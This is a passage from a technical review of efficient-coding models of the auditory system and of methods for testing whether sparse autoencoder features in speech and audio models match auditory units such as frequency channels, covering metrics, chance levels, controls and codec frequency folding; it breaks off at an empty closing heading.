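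The comparison with the auditory nerve used a measure of sharpness called $Q_{10}$, which is a filter's centre frequency divided by its bandwidth 10 decibels below the peak. On logarithmic axes, $Q_{10}$ rises with centre frequency $f$ in roughly a straight line, so

$$Q_{10} \propto f^{\beta}$$

A pure Fourier code has a $\beta$ of 1, a pure wavelet code has a $\beta$ of 0, and auditory nerve fibres in cats fall in between. Lewicki found a similar $\beta$ for codes learned from animal calls and environmental sounds combined, but not from either alone. English speech alone also gave a good match, perhaps because it contains both sustained vowels and brief consonants.

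### Kernels that can start at any moment

Cutting sound into fixed pieces causes problems. A click may fall across a boundary, and the dictionary needs several copies of the same short filter to cover different positions within a piece. In 2004, Smith and Lewicki, in *Learning efficient auditory codes using spikes predicts cochlear filters*, instead described a sound as a sum of short waveforms, called kernels, that can occur at any time:

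$$x(t) = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{n_m} s_i^m\,\phi_m(t-\tau_i^m) + \varepsilon(t)$$

Here $\phi_m$ is one of $M$ kernels and occurs $n_m$ times in the sound. Its $i$-th occurrence has strength $s_i^m$ and time $\tau_i^m$. The term $\varepsilon(t)$ is noise. Smith and Lewicki call each occurrence a spike, although they interpret its strength as the combined firing of a local group of nerve fibres.

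Training alternates between finding the spikes and improving the kernels. To find the spikes, a procedure called matching pursuit compares every kernel with the sound at every time. It records the time and strength of the best match, subtracts that kernel from the sound, and repeats the search on the remainder until no match exceeds a threshold. If the kernels have unit energy, a match of strength $s$ removes $s^2$ of the remaining energy. For a sound with energy 1, a match of strength 0.9 leaves 0.19, and a second match of strength 0.4 leaves 0.03, so two spikes describe most of the sound.

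The kernels then change while the spikes stay fixed. Each kernel moves towards whatever the code failed to explain at the times when that kernel was in use:

$$\Delta\phi_m \propto \sum_i s_i^m\,\left[x-\hat{x}\right]_{\tau_i^m}$$

The bracket stands for the stretch of leftover sound at the time of the spike. After each step, the program rescales the kernels and encodes the next recording.

Smith and Lewicki started with 30 kernels of random noise and trained them on English sentences. The kernels became tones at different frequencies, each with a sudden start and a gradual decay, and the filters of auditory nerve fibres have the same shape. They compared each kernel with impulse responses from cat auditory nerve fibres, which are estimates of how a fibre responds to a single click. For 25 of the 30 kernels, the correlation with a closely matching fibre was above 0.8, and for the other five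 it was above 0.5.

These correlations somewhat overstate the match between the model and the fibres. Smith and Lewicki chose fibres with a similar centre frequency and envelope from a large set of recordings, then aligned the phases by hand. With that selection and alignment, almost any brief tone would match fairly well. Two other findings are more persuasive. The kernels began as random noise but developed a sudden start, and the relation between bandwidth and centre frequency across the whole set of kernels closely followed the cat data.

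They also measured how efficient the code was. At 10 to 20 kilobits per second, it reproduced speech with about twice the fidelity of Fourier or wavelet codes. Gammatones, a standard mathematical approximation of cochlear filters, did nearly as well as the learned kernels. At the higher precision possible above 60 kilobits per second, however, the Fourier and wavelet codes were much better.

The match also covers only the linear part of the fibres' behaviour, though Schwartz and Simoncelli used a related theory to account for some of the nonlinear part. Smith and Lewicki knew of no biologically plausible procedure that could find the spikes as well as a computer does.

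### How much depends on the choice of sounds?

Smith and Lewicki found that kernels trained on music lasted longer than those trained on speech. If the training sounds change the kernels this much, a researcher could get kernels that match the auditory nerve by choosing suitable sounds.

Carlson, Ming and DeWeese (2012), in *Sparse Codes for Speech Predict Spectrotemporal Receptive Fields in the Inferior Colliculus*, describe how earlier researchers, including Smith and Lewicki in a 2006 follow-up, combined animal calls with two kinds of environmental sound and had to adjust the proportions to get results comparable with those from speech. The earlier researchers also had to select clean excerpts in which only one animal was calling, although calls in a forest often overlap. Because calls and environmental sounds shift $\beta$ in opposite directions, agreement after such adjustments is weak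 evidence.

Speech is better evidence because it needs no adjustment, but cats' ears did not evolve to hear speech. According to *Fine-grained statistical structure of speech* (2020), Lewicki suggested that speech evolved to suit the ear. If so, filters learned from other languages should be similar.

Stilp and Assgari tested fifteen languages, including Mandarin, Xhosa, Tahitian and Wari', using about ten minutes of each. In every language, sharpness rose with frequency, and in most of them the slope was close to the cat's. They judged this similarity by eye, by comparing regression lines on one graph. Five languages had only one talker each, and with a single talker ICA can learn the harmonics of that person's voice instead of general properties of the language. Swedish, one of the five, had a noticeably steeper slope than the rest. The general pattern seems to extend beyond English, but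 the study is weak evidence about differences between languages.

The filters also vary between classes of speech sound within a language. *The Efficient Coding of Speech* (2016) cites work in which the filters for stop consonants had fine time resolution and a shallow slope. These properties resemble those of certain cells in the cochlear nucleus, where the auditory nerve enters the brain. Perhaps different cells there specialise in different kinds of sound. But the theory is also easier to fit to the data if researchers can choose a different set of sounds for each type of cell.

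### Cat nerves and human ears

Nearly all of this evidence compares human speech with animal neurons. Stilp and Assgari found that the filters learned from several languages were somewhat sharper than cat fibres, especially when the recordings included many talkers, as in their Mandarin sample of 87. They note that human tuning also seems to be sharper than the cat's, which Verschooten and colleagues later found with nerve recordings. Speech filters may therefore match the overall sharpness of human tuning better than that of cats.

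The way sharpness changes with frequency fits less well. *Fine-grained statistical structure of speech* gives a $\beta$ of 0.7 to 0.8 for speech filters and about 0.6 for physiological measurements in mammals. The bandwidths that Oxenham and Shera measured in human listeners at 1 and 8 kHz give a lower value:

$$\frac{1000}{100} = 10, \qquad \frac{8000}{400} = 20, \qquad \beta \approx \frac{\log 2}{\log 8} \approx 0.33$$

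Human sharpness therefore doubles over these three octaves, whereas a $\beta$ of 0.7 would make it rise more than fourfold. The standard ERB formula gives an even smaller rise, from about 7.5 to 9. Oxenham and Shera's bandwidth measure differs from the one in $Q_{10}$, but the ratio between two frequencies should be similar under either measure if the filters keep the same shape. Two frequencies and eight listeners are limited evidence for a slope, but they suggest that the slope learned from human speech may match cats more closely than humans.

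A little evidence comes from human perception. *The Efficient Coding of Speech* cites an experiment in which listeners perceived artificially degraded speech better when it was made with filters that followed efficient coding than with simple linear filters. *Ecological origins of perceptual grouping principles in the auditory system* (2019) concludes that the way people group sounds is adapted to the statistics of natural sound. Both findings support efficient coding as a general principle of human hearing, but neither matches a learned element to a particular human neuron.

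### Speech spectrograms and the midbrain

Carlson and colleagues studied stages of hearing after the auditory nerve. They cut spectrograms of speech into 216-millisecond segments of 6,400 values each and reduced each segment to 200 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They learned dictionaries of 100, 200, 400 and 800 elements from these segments. Each element is a pattern over time and frequency, so it looks like an STRF. During encoding, elements with overlapping patterns suppress one another until only a few remain active.

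The learned elements depended strongly on the size of the dictionary. The data had 200 dimensions, so a dictionary with more than 200 elements was overcomplete. With 100 elements, the dictionary included stacks of harmonics, the onsets of sounds, and formants. With 800, it also included more complicated patterns, such as a harmonic stack that excites the element next to one that suppresses it. A larger dictionary can represent a complicated pattern with a single element instead of combining simpler ones. Carlson and colleagues argue that the midbrain and cortex may need overcomplete codes for the same reason, since the number of neurons grows along the auditory pathway.

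Several elements resembled published STRFs. Some had suppression followed by excitation at the same frequency, like the STRFs of neurons in the gerbil's inferior colliculus. Others were small checkerboards of excitation and suppression, like those found in the inferior colliculus of gerbils and cats and in the cat's thalamus, the next stage of the pathway. Diagonal patterns resembled the STRFs of neurons in bats and in the cat's auditory cortex. The shapes depend on the input, since sparse coding applied to photographs gives mostly small oriented edges, like those that drive neurons in primary visual cortex.

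However, Carlson and colleagues made only a qualitative comparison. They placed selected elements beside neurons that looked similar, and many of the neurons preferred higher frequencies or worked on a different timescale. An 800-element dictionary also offers more chances of a resemblance than a 100-element one. Some of its elements matched no known neuron, including a broad checkerboard that continued for many cycles. Such neurons may exist, since experimenters often test a neuron only with sounds near its best frequency, but until someone finds them, these elements count as failed or untested predictions.

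The researchers also trained dictionaries on cochleograms, which imitate the ear's filters more closely than ordinary spectrograms do. Unexpectedly, the spectrogram dictionaries looked more like the midbrain, while the cochleogram dictionaries had smoother and simpler shapes. The clearest numerical difference was that elements with fast temporal modulation had coarse spectral modulation in the 800-element spectrogram dictionary, as in the inferior colliculus, while a 100-element cochleogram dictionary showed no such trade-off. Because these two dictionaries also differed in size, the type of input alone may not explain this difference.

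It is also debatable how much the trade-off proves, because any pattern confined in both time and frequency is mathematically limited in how finely it can vary in both. Carlson and colleagues say the trade-off in the inferior colliculus is stronger than this limit requires. Młynarski and McDermott (2017), in *Learning Mid-Level Auditory Codes from Natural Sound Statistics*, found a trade-off in their learned patterns and considered it an inevitable consequence of the limit.

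He, Stevenson and Escabí (2023), in *Two stages of bandwidth scaling drives efficient neural coding of natural sounds*, built a model from the known filters of the cochlea and midbrain instead of learning filters from sound. They examined how the model represents natural sounds, including speech, and concluded that the scaling of filter bandwidths at both stages makes the code more efficient. This supports efficient coding theory without relying on matches between filter shapes, though it does not show that dictionary learning would find the same filters.

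### Combinations of patterns

Młynarski and McDermott wanted to predict neurons that nobody had yet described. They filtered sounds into 65 frequency bands spaced like the ear's channels, so the frequency channels were built into the input rather than learned. They then learned a dictionary of 128 time-frequency patterns and, on top of it, 100 second-layer units, each of which represents a combination of patterns that tend to get stronger or weaker together.

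The second layer ignores the exact activations of the first. When one speaker said "one" twice, the two sets of activations followed the same course but differed in detail. Młynarski and McDermott therefore modelled the expected size $\lambda_{i,t}$ of pattern $i$'s activation at time $t$:

$$\log \lambda_{i,t} = \sum_j (B_{j,i} * v_j)_t + \rho_i$$

Here $v_j$ is the activation of second-layer unit $j$ over time, $B_{j,i}$ is that unit's effect on pattern $i$, and $\rho_i$ is a constant. The asterisk means that the effect unfolds over time after each activation. This step was essential, because in pilot experiments a second round of ordinary sparse coding on top of the first did not find comparable structure.

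The training sounds again affected the dictionary. Speech produced stacks of harmonics in the first layer, while a mixture of environmental sounds and animal calls produced hisses instead. Młynarski and McDermott contrast this with images, where sparse coding finds much the same edges across collections. They suggest that neurons in auditory cortex may be similarly diverse.

Some second-layer units combined similar patterns, such as a range of high-frequency ones. Many others were opponent units, which become more active when one group of patterns strengthens and another weakens. One opponent unit seemed to distinguish male from female voices. Its 25 most positive responses were all to vowels spoken by men, and 23 of its 25 most negative responses were to vowels spoken by women. Młynarski and McDermott knew of no auditory neurons with this kind of opponent tuning, although there are similar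 examples in vision.

Where Młynarski and McDermott could compare their model with recordings from cats, it matched only broad trends. Second-layer units preferred slower and coarser modulations than first-layer patterns did, and neurons in the cat's cortex differ from those in its thalamus in the same way. Second-layer units were also less selective, which parallels a difference between layers of the cat's cortex. These similarities are between populations, and Młynarski and McDermott do not suggest that the model's layers correspond to particular places in the brain.

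The evidence therefore gets weaker further from the ear. For the auditory nerve, Smith and Lewicki gave a correlation for each kernel. The midbrain evidence consists of individual resemblances judged by eye, and the cortical evidence is mostly trends. *The Opponent Channel Population Code of Sound Location Is an Efficient Representation* (2015) lists other studies that relate sparse codes to primary auditory cortex, including its layout and its sensitivity to harmonics. But Carlson and colleagues note that an early attempt by Klein and colleagues to model this area did not capture most of the neurons' specific shapes. None of the learned dictionaries described here was tested against the phonetic features that Mesgarani and colleagues found in human superior temporal gyrus.

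### From sound to network activations

An SAE starts from what a network has already computed, which may help it reach more abstract units. Młynarski and McDermott needed a specially designed nonlinear step to get from simple patterns to combinations, whereas a speech model has many nonlinear layers, all shaped by training. A sparse dictionary learned from waveforms can show that the statistics of sound are enough, given a few assumptions, to produce an ear-like filter. Finding the same filter with an SAE would not show this, because the SAE's features also depend on the network's training.

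Smith and Lewicki's kernels can start at any sample, so their spikes can follow the individual cycles of a tone, as auditory nerve fibres can. A feature in HuBERT or Whisper can change only once every 20 milliseconds, so it cannot follow the cycles of a 1 kHz tone, which completes 20 in that time. Smith and Lewicki also used matching pursuit, which subtracts each matched kernel from the sound before selecting the next, whereas an SAE calculates all its activations in a single pass.

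The most practical difference is that a researcher can compare elements learned from sound directly with a measurement from a neuron, because Smith and Lewicki's kernels are waveforms and Carlson's dictionary elements are patches of spectrogram. The direction of a HuBERT feature has no time or frequency axis, so the researcher has to play sounds to the network and infer the feature's receptive field from the responses.

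An obvious way to find what a feature responds to is to average the sounds that activate it most. Młynarski and McDermott tried this on their own model, where they already knew the correct patterns, and the averages looked very different. Natural sounds contain many components that occur together, so the average can include components that the unit does not respond to. Młynarski and McDermott avoided this problem by generating sound patterns from the model itself. This isn't possible for an SAE on HuBERT or Whisper's encoder, because the SAE's decoder produces activations instead of sound.

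## How can a match between a feature and an auditory unit be tested?

Suppose a HuBERT feature seems to respond to /ɑ/. The weakest evidence that it matches an auditory unit is a correlation between its activation and a label, such as whether each frame contains /ɑ/. The evidence is stronger if the feature is active for nearly all /ɑ/ frames and few others, and stronger still if a whole set of features pairs off with a whole set of auditory units. A researcher can then check whether the feature and the unit respond in the same way to sounds designed to rule out other explanations. The hardest test is whether changing the feature alters the model's behaviour as one would expect from the unit.

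### Agreement with a label

A correlation with /ɑ/ is weak evidence because /ɑ/ is also loud, voiced and a vowel, so a feature for any of these properties would correlate with it too. Precision and recall are more informative. Precision is the share of the feature's active frames that contain /ɑ/, and recall is the share of /ɑ/ frames in which the feature is active. The F1 score is high only when both are high:

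$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 frames, 40 contain /ɑ/. Feature A is active in 10 frames, 9 of which contain /ɑ/. Feature B is active in 100 frames, including all 40 that contain /ɑ/.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Feature B | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

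Aparin and colleagues used two rules that would give different results for these features. They gave a feature a phoneme label if the phoneme was present in more than half of its active frames, which is true only of A. To find features for labels such as laughter, they looked for an F1 above 0.5, which only B reaches. Neither feature is a good match for /ɑ/, since A misses most cases and B mostly responds to other sounds. Their F1 search also tried many activation thresholds for each feature and accepted the feature if any threshold gave an F1 above 0.5, so the scores are somewhat inflated unless the threshold also works on new recordings.

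Another common score, the AUC, is the probability that a random frame with the label activates the feature more strongly than a random frame without it. A high AUC can be misleading when the label is rare. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) looked for neurons in a language model that detected particular two-word phrases. The selected neurons had an average AUC of 0.988, yet the text that activated them most strongly almost never contained the phrase. At that AUC, about 1.2 per cent of unlabelled items outrank a typical labelled one, so if there are 10,000 unlabelled items for each labelled one, about 120 of them outrank it.

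### Why a good regression fit is not a match

Neuroscientists often compare networks with brains through encoding models, which predict the response of each neuron, electrode site or voxel from a weighted sum of the network's activations. An accurate prediction supports the claim that some mix of activations reproduces the response, which is weaker than the claim that a single feature matches an auditory unit.

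Two frequency channels are enough to show the difference. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the strength of the sound at 500 Hz and at 2 kHz. Assume that they vary independently, and scale each to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose a dictionary has these two features:

$$f_1 = \frac{u_1 + u_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad f_2 = \frac{u_1 - u_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

A regression can recover both channels perfectly:

$$u_1 = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

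But the correlation between $u_1$ and either feature is only $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, and no feature does better for $u_2$. A tone at 500 Hz changes both features, and so does a tone at 2 kHz, so neither feature is a frequency channel. (SAE activations cannot be negative, but adding a constant to each feature would fix this without changing the correlations.)

The feature directions are at 45 degrees to the channel axes. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which checks whether the same pairs of sounds are similar in both systems, would not detect this rotation either, because rotating the axes doesn't change the distances between sounds. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) points out that several other popular measures also ignore rotations.

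The correlation falls as more units are mixed together. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) shows that it drops to $1/\sqrt{n}$ when one system has pure units and the other mixes $n$ of them equally, which gives 0.58 for three units and 0.32 for ten. Brain recordings may also mix signals. If an electrode picks up ten independent signals equally, even a perfect copy of one of them will correlate with the recording at only 0.32. One-to-one tests therefore need recordings from single neurons, or components that an analysis has already separated.

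A regression that predicts a voxel from a few features comes closer to a match than one that uses a weighted sum of thousands. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) predicted each voxel from a small set of SAE features, and much the same features recurred across eight people. A feature for emotions helped to drive 144 of 160 voxels that preferred abstract content, and a feature for scenery suppressed 156 of them. However, each voxel still corresponds to a mixture of features.

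Better prediction also does not mean that the features are the right units. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.285 between brain responses to language and predictions from about 16,000 SAE features, compared with 0.251 for principal components. But predictions based on answers to about 100 questions reached 0.278, not significantly different from the SAE result.

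If no feature matches a unit, but a regression on the base model's activations can recover it, the model has the information in some other form. *Representation Biases* describes how networks represent some properties much more strongly than others, for example because they are simpler or more common. An SAE minimises squared error, so it may well leave out a weakly represented property even if the base model uses it.

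### Pairing features with units

One simple way to compare two sets is to pair each auditory unit with the feature that correlates best with it, then average the correlations. Khosla and Williams call this semi-matching and show that it favours large sets. In their example, networks X and Y have three units each and nothing in common, while network Z contains copies of all six. Under semi-matching, X and Y both match Z perfectly.

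Their alternative, soft matching, takes every unit on both sides into account:

$$s(X,Y) = \max_{P} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\text{corr}(x_i, y_j)$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_j$ are the responses of individual units to the same sounds, and $P_{ij}$ is the weight given to pairing them. The weights cannot be negative, and they must add up to $1/N_x$ for each of the $N_x$ units in X and to $1/N_y$ for each of the $N_y$ units in Y. When the sets are the same size, the score is the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing, which is 0.71 for the two rotated channels. X and Z score 0.5, because half of Z's units have no counterpart in X.

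Soft matching is less suitable for testing whether a large dictionary contains a small set of auditory units. If a dictionary of 6,144 features had a perfect copy of each of the 37 or so frequency channels that span the range of hearing, those copies would add only 37/6,144, or about 0.006, to the score. A better measure for this question matches each auditory unit to its own feature and ignores the features left over. Khosla and Williams define this measure too, but it gives large dictionaries an advantage, as semi-matching does, so a researcher has to compare the result with that of a random dictionary of the same size.

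*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) also measures uniqueness. It finds the best match for each SAE feature among a set of known true features, then divides the number of different matches by the number of SAE features. If the best matches for 40 features covered only ten phonemes, the uniqueness would be 0.25, and a count of 40 phoneme features would be misleading.

One-to-one matching makes sense only if the axes of a system are not arbitrary. Khosla and Williams tested this in image networks by gradually rotating the activations of one network and comparing them with those of another. The soft matching score fell as the rotation increased, even between networks with different architectures or training images, so the networks had developed partly similar units. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) call such non-arbitrary axes privileged. In *Privileged representational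 axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, they report that these axes are also consistent between individual brains, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense.

This supports looking for individual units in brains, but it may not apply to the raw activations of HuBERT and Whisper. Khosla and Williams suggest that axes become special because networks apply nonlinear functions to each unit separately, and a transformer's residual stream has no such function. An SAE does apply one to its own features, so its axes are not arbitrary, but they may still differ from the brain's. The rotation test could help check this. If rotating an audio dictionary does not weaken its match with a set of auditory units, the individual features were not responsible for the match.

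*Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla, 2025) introduces a test that does not require pairing units. The test splits each system's responses into 20 components, records which pairs of images have the same strongest component, and compares these records between systems. In simulations, rotation lowered this score but not the RSA score. The method resembles the one Norman-Haignere and colleagues used on auditory cortex, so their recordings would be a natural dataset for trying it on sound.

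A low RSA score can also be misleading. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, consider two systems that pack the same $n$ features into $m$ dimensions in unrelated ways. The expected RSA score is roughly $m/(m+n)$. For 6,144 features in 768 dimensions this is 0.11, although both systems have exactly the same features. Two systems that share only some features can score higher if they compress their features less. This is a good reason to compare features instead of raw activations, provided the SAE has recovered the right features.

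### Controlled sounds

In ordinary recordings, many properties of sound vary together. In *Reconstructing voice identity from noninvasive auditory cortex recordings*, Lamothe et al. related a network's representation of voices to activity in auditory cortex. A reviewer objected that one of the representation's main dimensions seemed to reflect pitch, so the apparent match for voice identity might partly be a match for pitch.

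A better approach is to give the model the sounds that researchers used to identify the unit. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* does the equivalent for vision, using 514 patterns of rotating motion to compare networks with neurons from a motion area of the monkey brain. The neurons typically had a single preferred direction of rotation, while units in several of the networks often had more than one.

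For a frequency channel at 1 kHz, a researcher could play a tone in notched noise and raise the noise until adding the tone no longer changed the feature's activation by some fixed amount. If the feature matches the standard human filter, a notch extending 100 Hz either side of the tone should allow about 9 decibels more noise than no notch. A pitch feature should meet Bendor and Wang's conditions for neurons by responding to a sound with a missing fundamental but not to any of its harmonics alone. A voicing feature's activation should change abruptly somewhere along a series of sounds from /b/ to /p/.

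Many features that correlate with the right label would fail these tests, but a failure is harder to interpret than a success. HuBERT-base was trained on audiobooks, so a feature might respond oddly to pure tones simply because there were none in the training data.

### Changing the feature

The tests described so far only observe the feature. To find out what it does, a researcher can raise or lower its activation, pass the result through the SAE's decoder, and run the rest of the base model on the output.

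Aparin and colleagues did this with Whisper, which sometimes detects speech in recordings that contain none. Adjusting 100 features reduced the rate of false detections from 0.37 to 0.11, averaged over three collections of sounds, while the word error rate on real speech rose from 5.1 to 5.5 per cent. Tripling the adjustment raised the word error rate to 98.4 per cent. Some of the improvement may have come from the SAE's reconstruction rather than the adjustment, because on one collection, passing the activations through the SAE without adjusting them reduced the rate of false detections from 0.51 to 0.36. An edit therefore needs to be compared with an unedited reconstruction.

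This experiment changed 100 features at once and did not test a unit of hearing. A narrower test would switch off one voicing feature. If the feature matches voicing, Whisper should write "pad" for "bad" more often, but not "dad", because "d" differs from "b" in where the speaker makes the consonant. If Whisper left out the word instead, the feature would matter for recognising speech, but not in the way that voicing does. The researcher could then check whether listeners make the same mistakes when noise hides the cues to voicing. This comparison is indirect, since nobody can switch off one phonetic feature in a listener's brain.

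### The cost of searching thousands of features

With enough features to choose from, one will correlate with almost anything by chance. If $M$ unrelated features are compared with a signal over $N$ independent samples, the best correlation is roughly

$$r_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln M}{N}}$$

For one of the AudioSAE dictionaries, with 6,144 features, this gives

$$\begin{aligned} N = 1{,}000:\quad & \sqrt{17.4/1{,}000} \approx 0.13 \\ N = 100:\quad & \sqrt{17.4/100} \approx 0.42 \end{aligned}$$

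The formula's values are slightly too high, and the exact values are nearer 0.12 and 0.38. The number of samples matters much more than the number of features. Searching all 24 dictionaries, with about 147,000 features, would raise the value for 1,000 samples only from 0.13 to 0.15.

Neighbouring frames of speech usually contain the same sound, so they are not independent samples. A thousand frames last only 20 seconds. If one frame in five adds new information, they count as about 200 independent samples, and the best chance correlation rises to about 0.3. Leonard and colleagues' encoding model predicted the firing of single neurons with an average correlation of only 0.18, so a real match with a noisy neuron could easily have a lower correlation than the best chance matches.

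The formula also assumes well-behaved signals, but SAE features are zero most of the time. A feature that is active in only three frames can match a rare label very well by coincidence. It is safer to measure the chance level directly. The researcher shifts the auditory signal in time so that it no longer lines up with the features, repeats the whole search, including any choice of layer or threshold, and records the best match. After repeating this with many different shifts, the researcher checks that the match with the unshifted signal is better than nearly all of the recorded ones.

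### Controls

A match that is clearly better than chance may still have little to do with dictionary learning, or with anything the base model learned. Five comparisons help to rule this out:

- The feature should match the unit better than the base model's raw neurons do. Aparin and colleagues found that one or two raw HuBERT dimensions were enough to distinguish one spoken vowel from the others, and so were one or two SAE features. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that imitate a layer's computation, in language models. In late layers, features that closely copied a single neuron accounted for about half of all feature activity or more.
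- It should also do better than a simple acoustic description, such as loudness, pitch or the energy in one mel band. This matters most for Whisper, whose input is already divided into mel bands.
- The match should be weaker in an SAE trained on an untrained base model, which has the same architecture but random weights. If the match is just as good there, it comes from the architecture or the input and not from what the model learned about sound.
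- A random dictionary of the same size and sparsity should do worse. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, build one by fixing the feature directions at random values and training only the rest of the SAE, and in language models it came close to ordinary SAEs on several standard tests.
- The match should hold for new sounds. The researcher should choose the feature, layer and threshold on one set of recordings and measure the match on another, preferably with different speakers as well as different sentences. Otherwise a feature for one person's voice could pass as a feature for a vowel that this person happened to say often.

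## Do audio models have features for frequency, pitch and loudness?

The ear's frequency channels are the best-supported units of hearing. But a Whisper feature that responded only to energy near 1 kHz would prove little, because it could be copying one of the mel bands in Whisper's input.

Grasse and Tata (2026) give a similar example for musical notes in *Musical Training, but not Mere Exposure to Music*. They tested whether networks represent notes an octave apart as similar, and ran the same test on the constant-Q transform, a fixed calculation whose frequency bands are spaced like the notes of the Western scale. The transform passed without training because its design guarantees the result.

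AudioSAE does not settle the question either. Aparin and colleagues report a "frequency analysis", but it counts how often features fire, not acoustic frequency. Their most relevant result is an automatic description of one feature as "high-pitched beeping".

### Filters learned from waveforms

Models that start from the raw waveform are a fairer test. One is wav2vec 2.0, a self-supervised speech model whose front end, like HuBERT's, has seven convolution layers and produces a vector every 20 milliseconds. Vieting, Schlüter and Ney (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of the wav2vec 2.0 Feature Extractor*, examined the filters in the first layer. Many passed a band of frequencies, but the bands were wide, and the filters also let through frequencies outside them. The centres of the bands were spaced roughly evenly in hertz, unlike the ear's. About a quarter of the filters peaked at the very bottom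 or top of the frequency range, and several had more than one band.

A different front end, trained in a similar speech recogniser, learned filters much more like gammatones, and so more like the cochlea's. They were unevenly spaced and widened with frequency. *Unified Learnable 2D Convolutional Feature Extraction for ASR* (2025) also found gammatone-like filters in a newer design. In *Fully Convolutional Speech Recognition* (2018), the learned filters followed a scale shaped like the mel scale, but with more filters at low frequencies. Training on waveforms can therefore produce roughly ear-like filters without a mel spectrogram as input.

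The difference between the two front ends that Vieting and colleagues compared may owe more to their design than to their training. A filter that covers $K$ samples at a sampling rate of $f_s$ can separate frequencies about $f_s/K$ apart. At 16,000 samples per second, this gives

$$\begin{aligned} \text{wav2vec 2.0, 10 samples:}\quad & 16{,}000/10 = 1{,}600\text{ Hz} \\ \text{other front end, 160 samples:}\quad & 16{,}000/160 = 100\text{ Hz} \end{aligned}$$

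The first layer of wav2vec 2.0 cannot learn a filter as narrow as the ear's channel at 1 kHz, which is about 133 Hz wide. Its later layers combine information over 25 milliseconds, which allows a resolution of about 40 Hz.

The more selective filters also seem to contribute most to recognition accuracy. When Vieting and colleagues switched off the 20 least selective of the other front end's 150 filters, the word error rate hardly changed, but switching off only the five most selective clearly raised it.

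Choi and Yeo (2022), in *Opening the Black Box of wav2vec Feature Encoder*, tested the whole wav2vec 2.0 front end with pure tones from 10 Hz to 8 kHz. The output vectors lay in order of frequency, and equal steps in hertz moved them by about equal distances, unlike on the mel scale. Vieting and colleagues found less even spacing. These results concern filters and whole vectors, so they don't show what an SAE would find in them.

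### How codecs fold frequencies together

A codec also starts from the waveform, but it compresses the sound into far fewer vectors per second. In *Structural Bottlenecks on Frequency Representation in End-to-End Audio Models*, Cosme-Clifford (2026) argues that this compression makes different frequencies indistinguishable. The study covers the codecs EnCodec and DAC, and the encoder of the music generator Stable Audio.

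The version of EnCodec in this study produces 150 vectors per second. Between one vector and the next, a 200 Hz tone completes one and a third cycles, and an 800 Hz tone completes five and a third. Someone who sees only these moments cannot tell either tone from one that completes a third of a cycle each time, which would be a 50 Hz tone. In general, a frequency $f$ appears at

$$\phi(f) = f \bmod f_s$$

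where $f_s$ is now the number of vectors per second. Engineers normally prevent this folding by filtering out high frequencies before they reduce the sampling rate, but none of the three encoders includes such a filter.

The effect on a musical note depends on the arithmetic. For the first six harmonics of two notes in EnCodec,

$$\begin{aligned} 200, 400, 600, 800, 1000, 1200 \;&\to\; 50, 100, 0, 50, 100, 0 \\ 220, 440, 660, 880, 1100, 1320 \;&\to\; 70, 140, 60, 130, 50, 120 \end{aligned}$$

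The six harmonics of the 200 Hz note share three values, so the collapse rate, the share of components lost in this way, is $(6-3)/6$, or 50 per cent. The 220 Hz note loses none. (The rule is slightly generous. At 150 samples per second, a 100 Hz oscillation also looks like a 50 Hz one, so a stricter count would leave the 200 Hz note with only two distinct values.)

Cosme-Clifford played 643 synthetic mixtures of tones to each encoder and looked for the predicted peaks in the spectrum of each output channel over time. Predicted and measured collapse rates correlated at about 0.99. Cosme-Clifford also measured how narrowly the channels of the last encoder layer were tuned, and compared the narrowest tuning with the theoretical limit set by the stretch of sound that reaches each output.

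| | EnCodec | DAC | Stable Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors per second | 150 | 86.13 | 21.53 |
| Predicted collapse rate | 31% | 28% | 29% |
| Measured collapse rate | 35% | 31% | 32% |
| Narrowest filter | 14.2 Hz (10 × limit) | 8.3 Hz (35 × limit) | 1.5 Hz (31 × limit) |
| Narrowest filter after the repair | 6.9 Hz (1.6 × new limit) | 4.6 Hz (2.2 × new limit) | 2.1 Hz (1.5 × new limit) |

These collapse rates may not hold for ordinary music. Cosme-Clifford's recipe implies that 343 of the 643 signals had a fundamental at a simple fraction of the encoder's output rate, where folding does the most damage. Strongly inharmonic mixtures showed almost no collapse.

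A codec may preserve frequency information despite folding. The measurement follows each channel over time, but a codec could also represent frequency by which channels are strong. Choi and Yeo's experiments suggest that wav2vec 2.0 does this. Its front end produces 50 vectors per second, so 200 Hz and 800 Hz both fold to zero. Yet the vectors changed when Choi and Yeo inserted a burst of 800 Hz into a 200 Hz tone. An SAE reads one vector at a time, so it depends on this pattern across channels. Folding might still affect its features, for example by making them fluctuate during a steady tone.

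The filter widths are weak evidence about human frequency channels. Cosme-Clifford measured them with tones between 1 Hz and half the output rate, which is 75 Hz for EnCodec and 11 Hz for Stable Audio. Most of the range of human hearing is above 75 Hz. A simple calculation from the encoders' kernel sizes and downsampling steps, without any learned weights, also predicted the widths to within 2 Hz, so engineers largely determined them before training began, as with the mel spectrogram.

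### Repairing the codec's frequency axis

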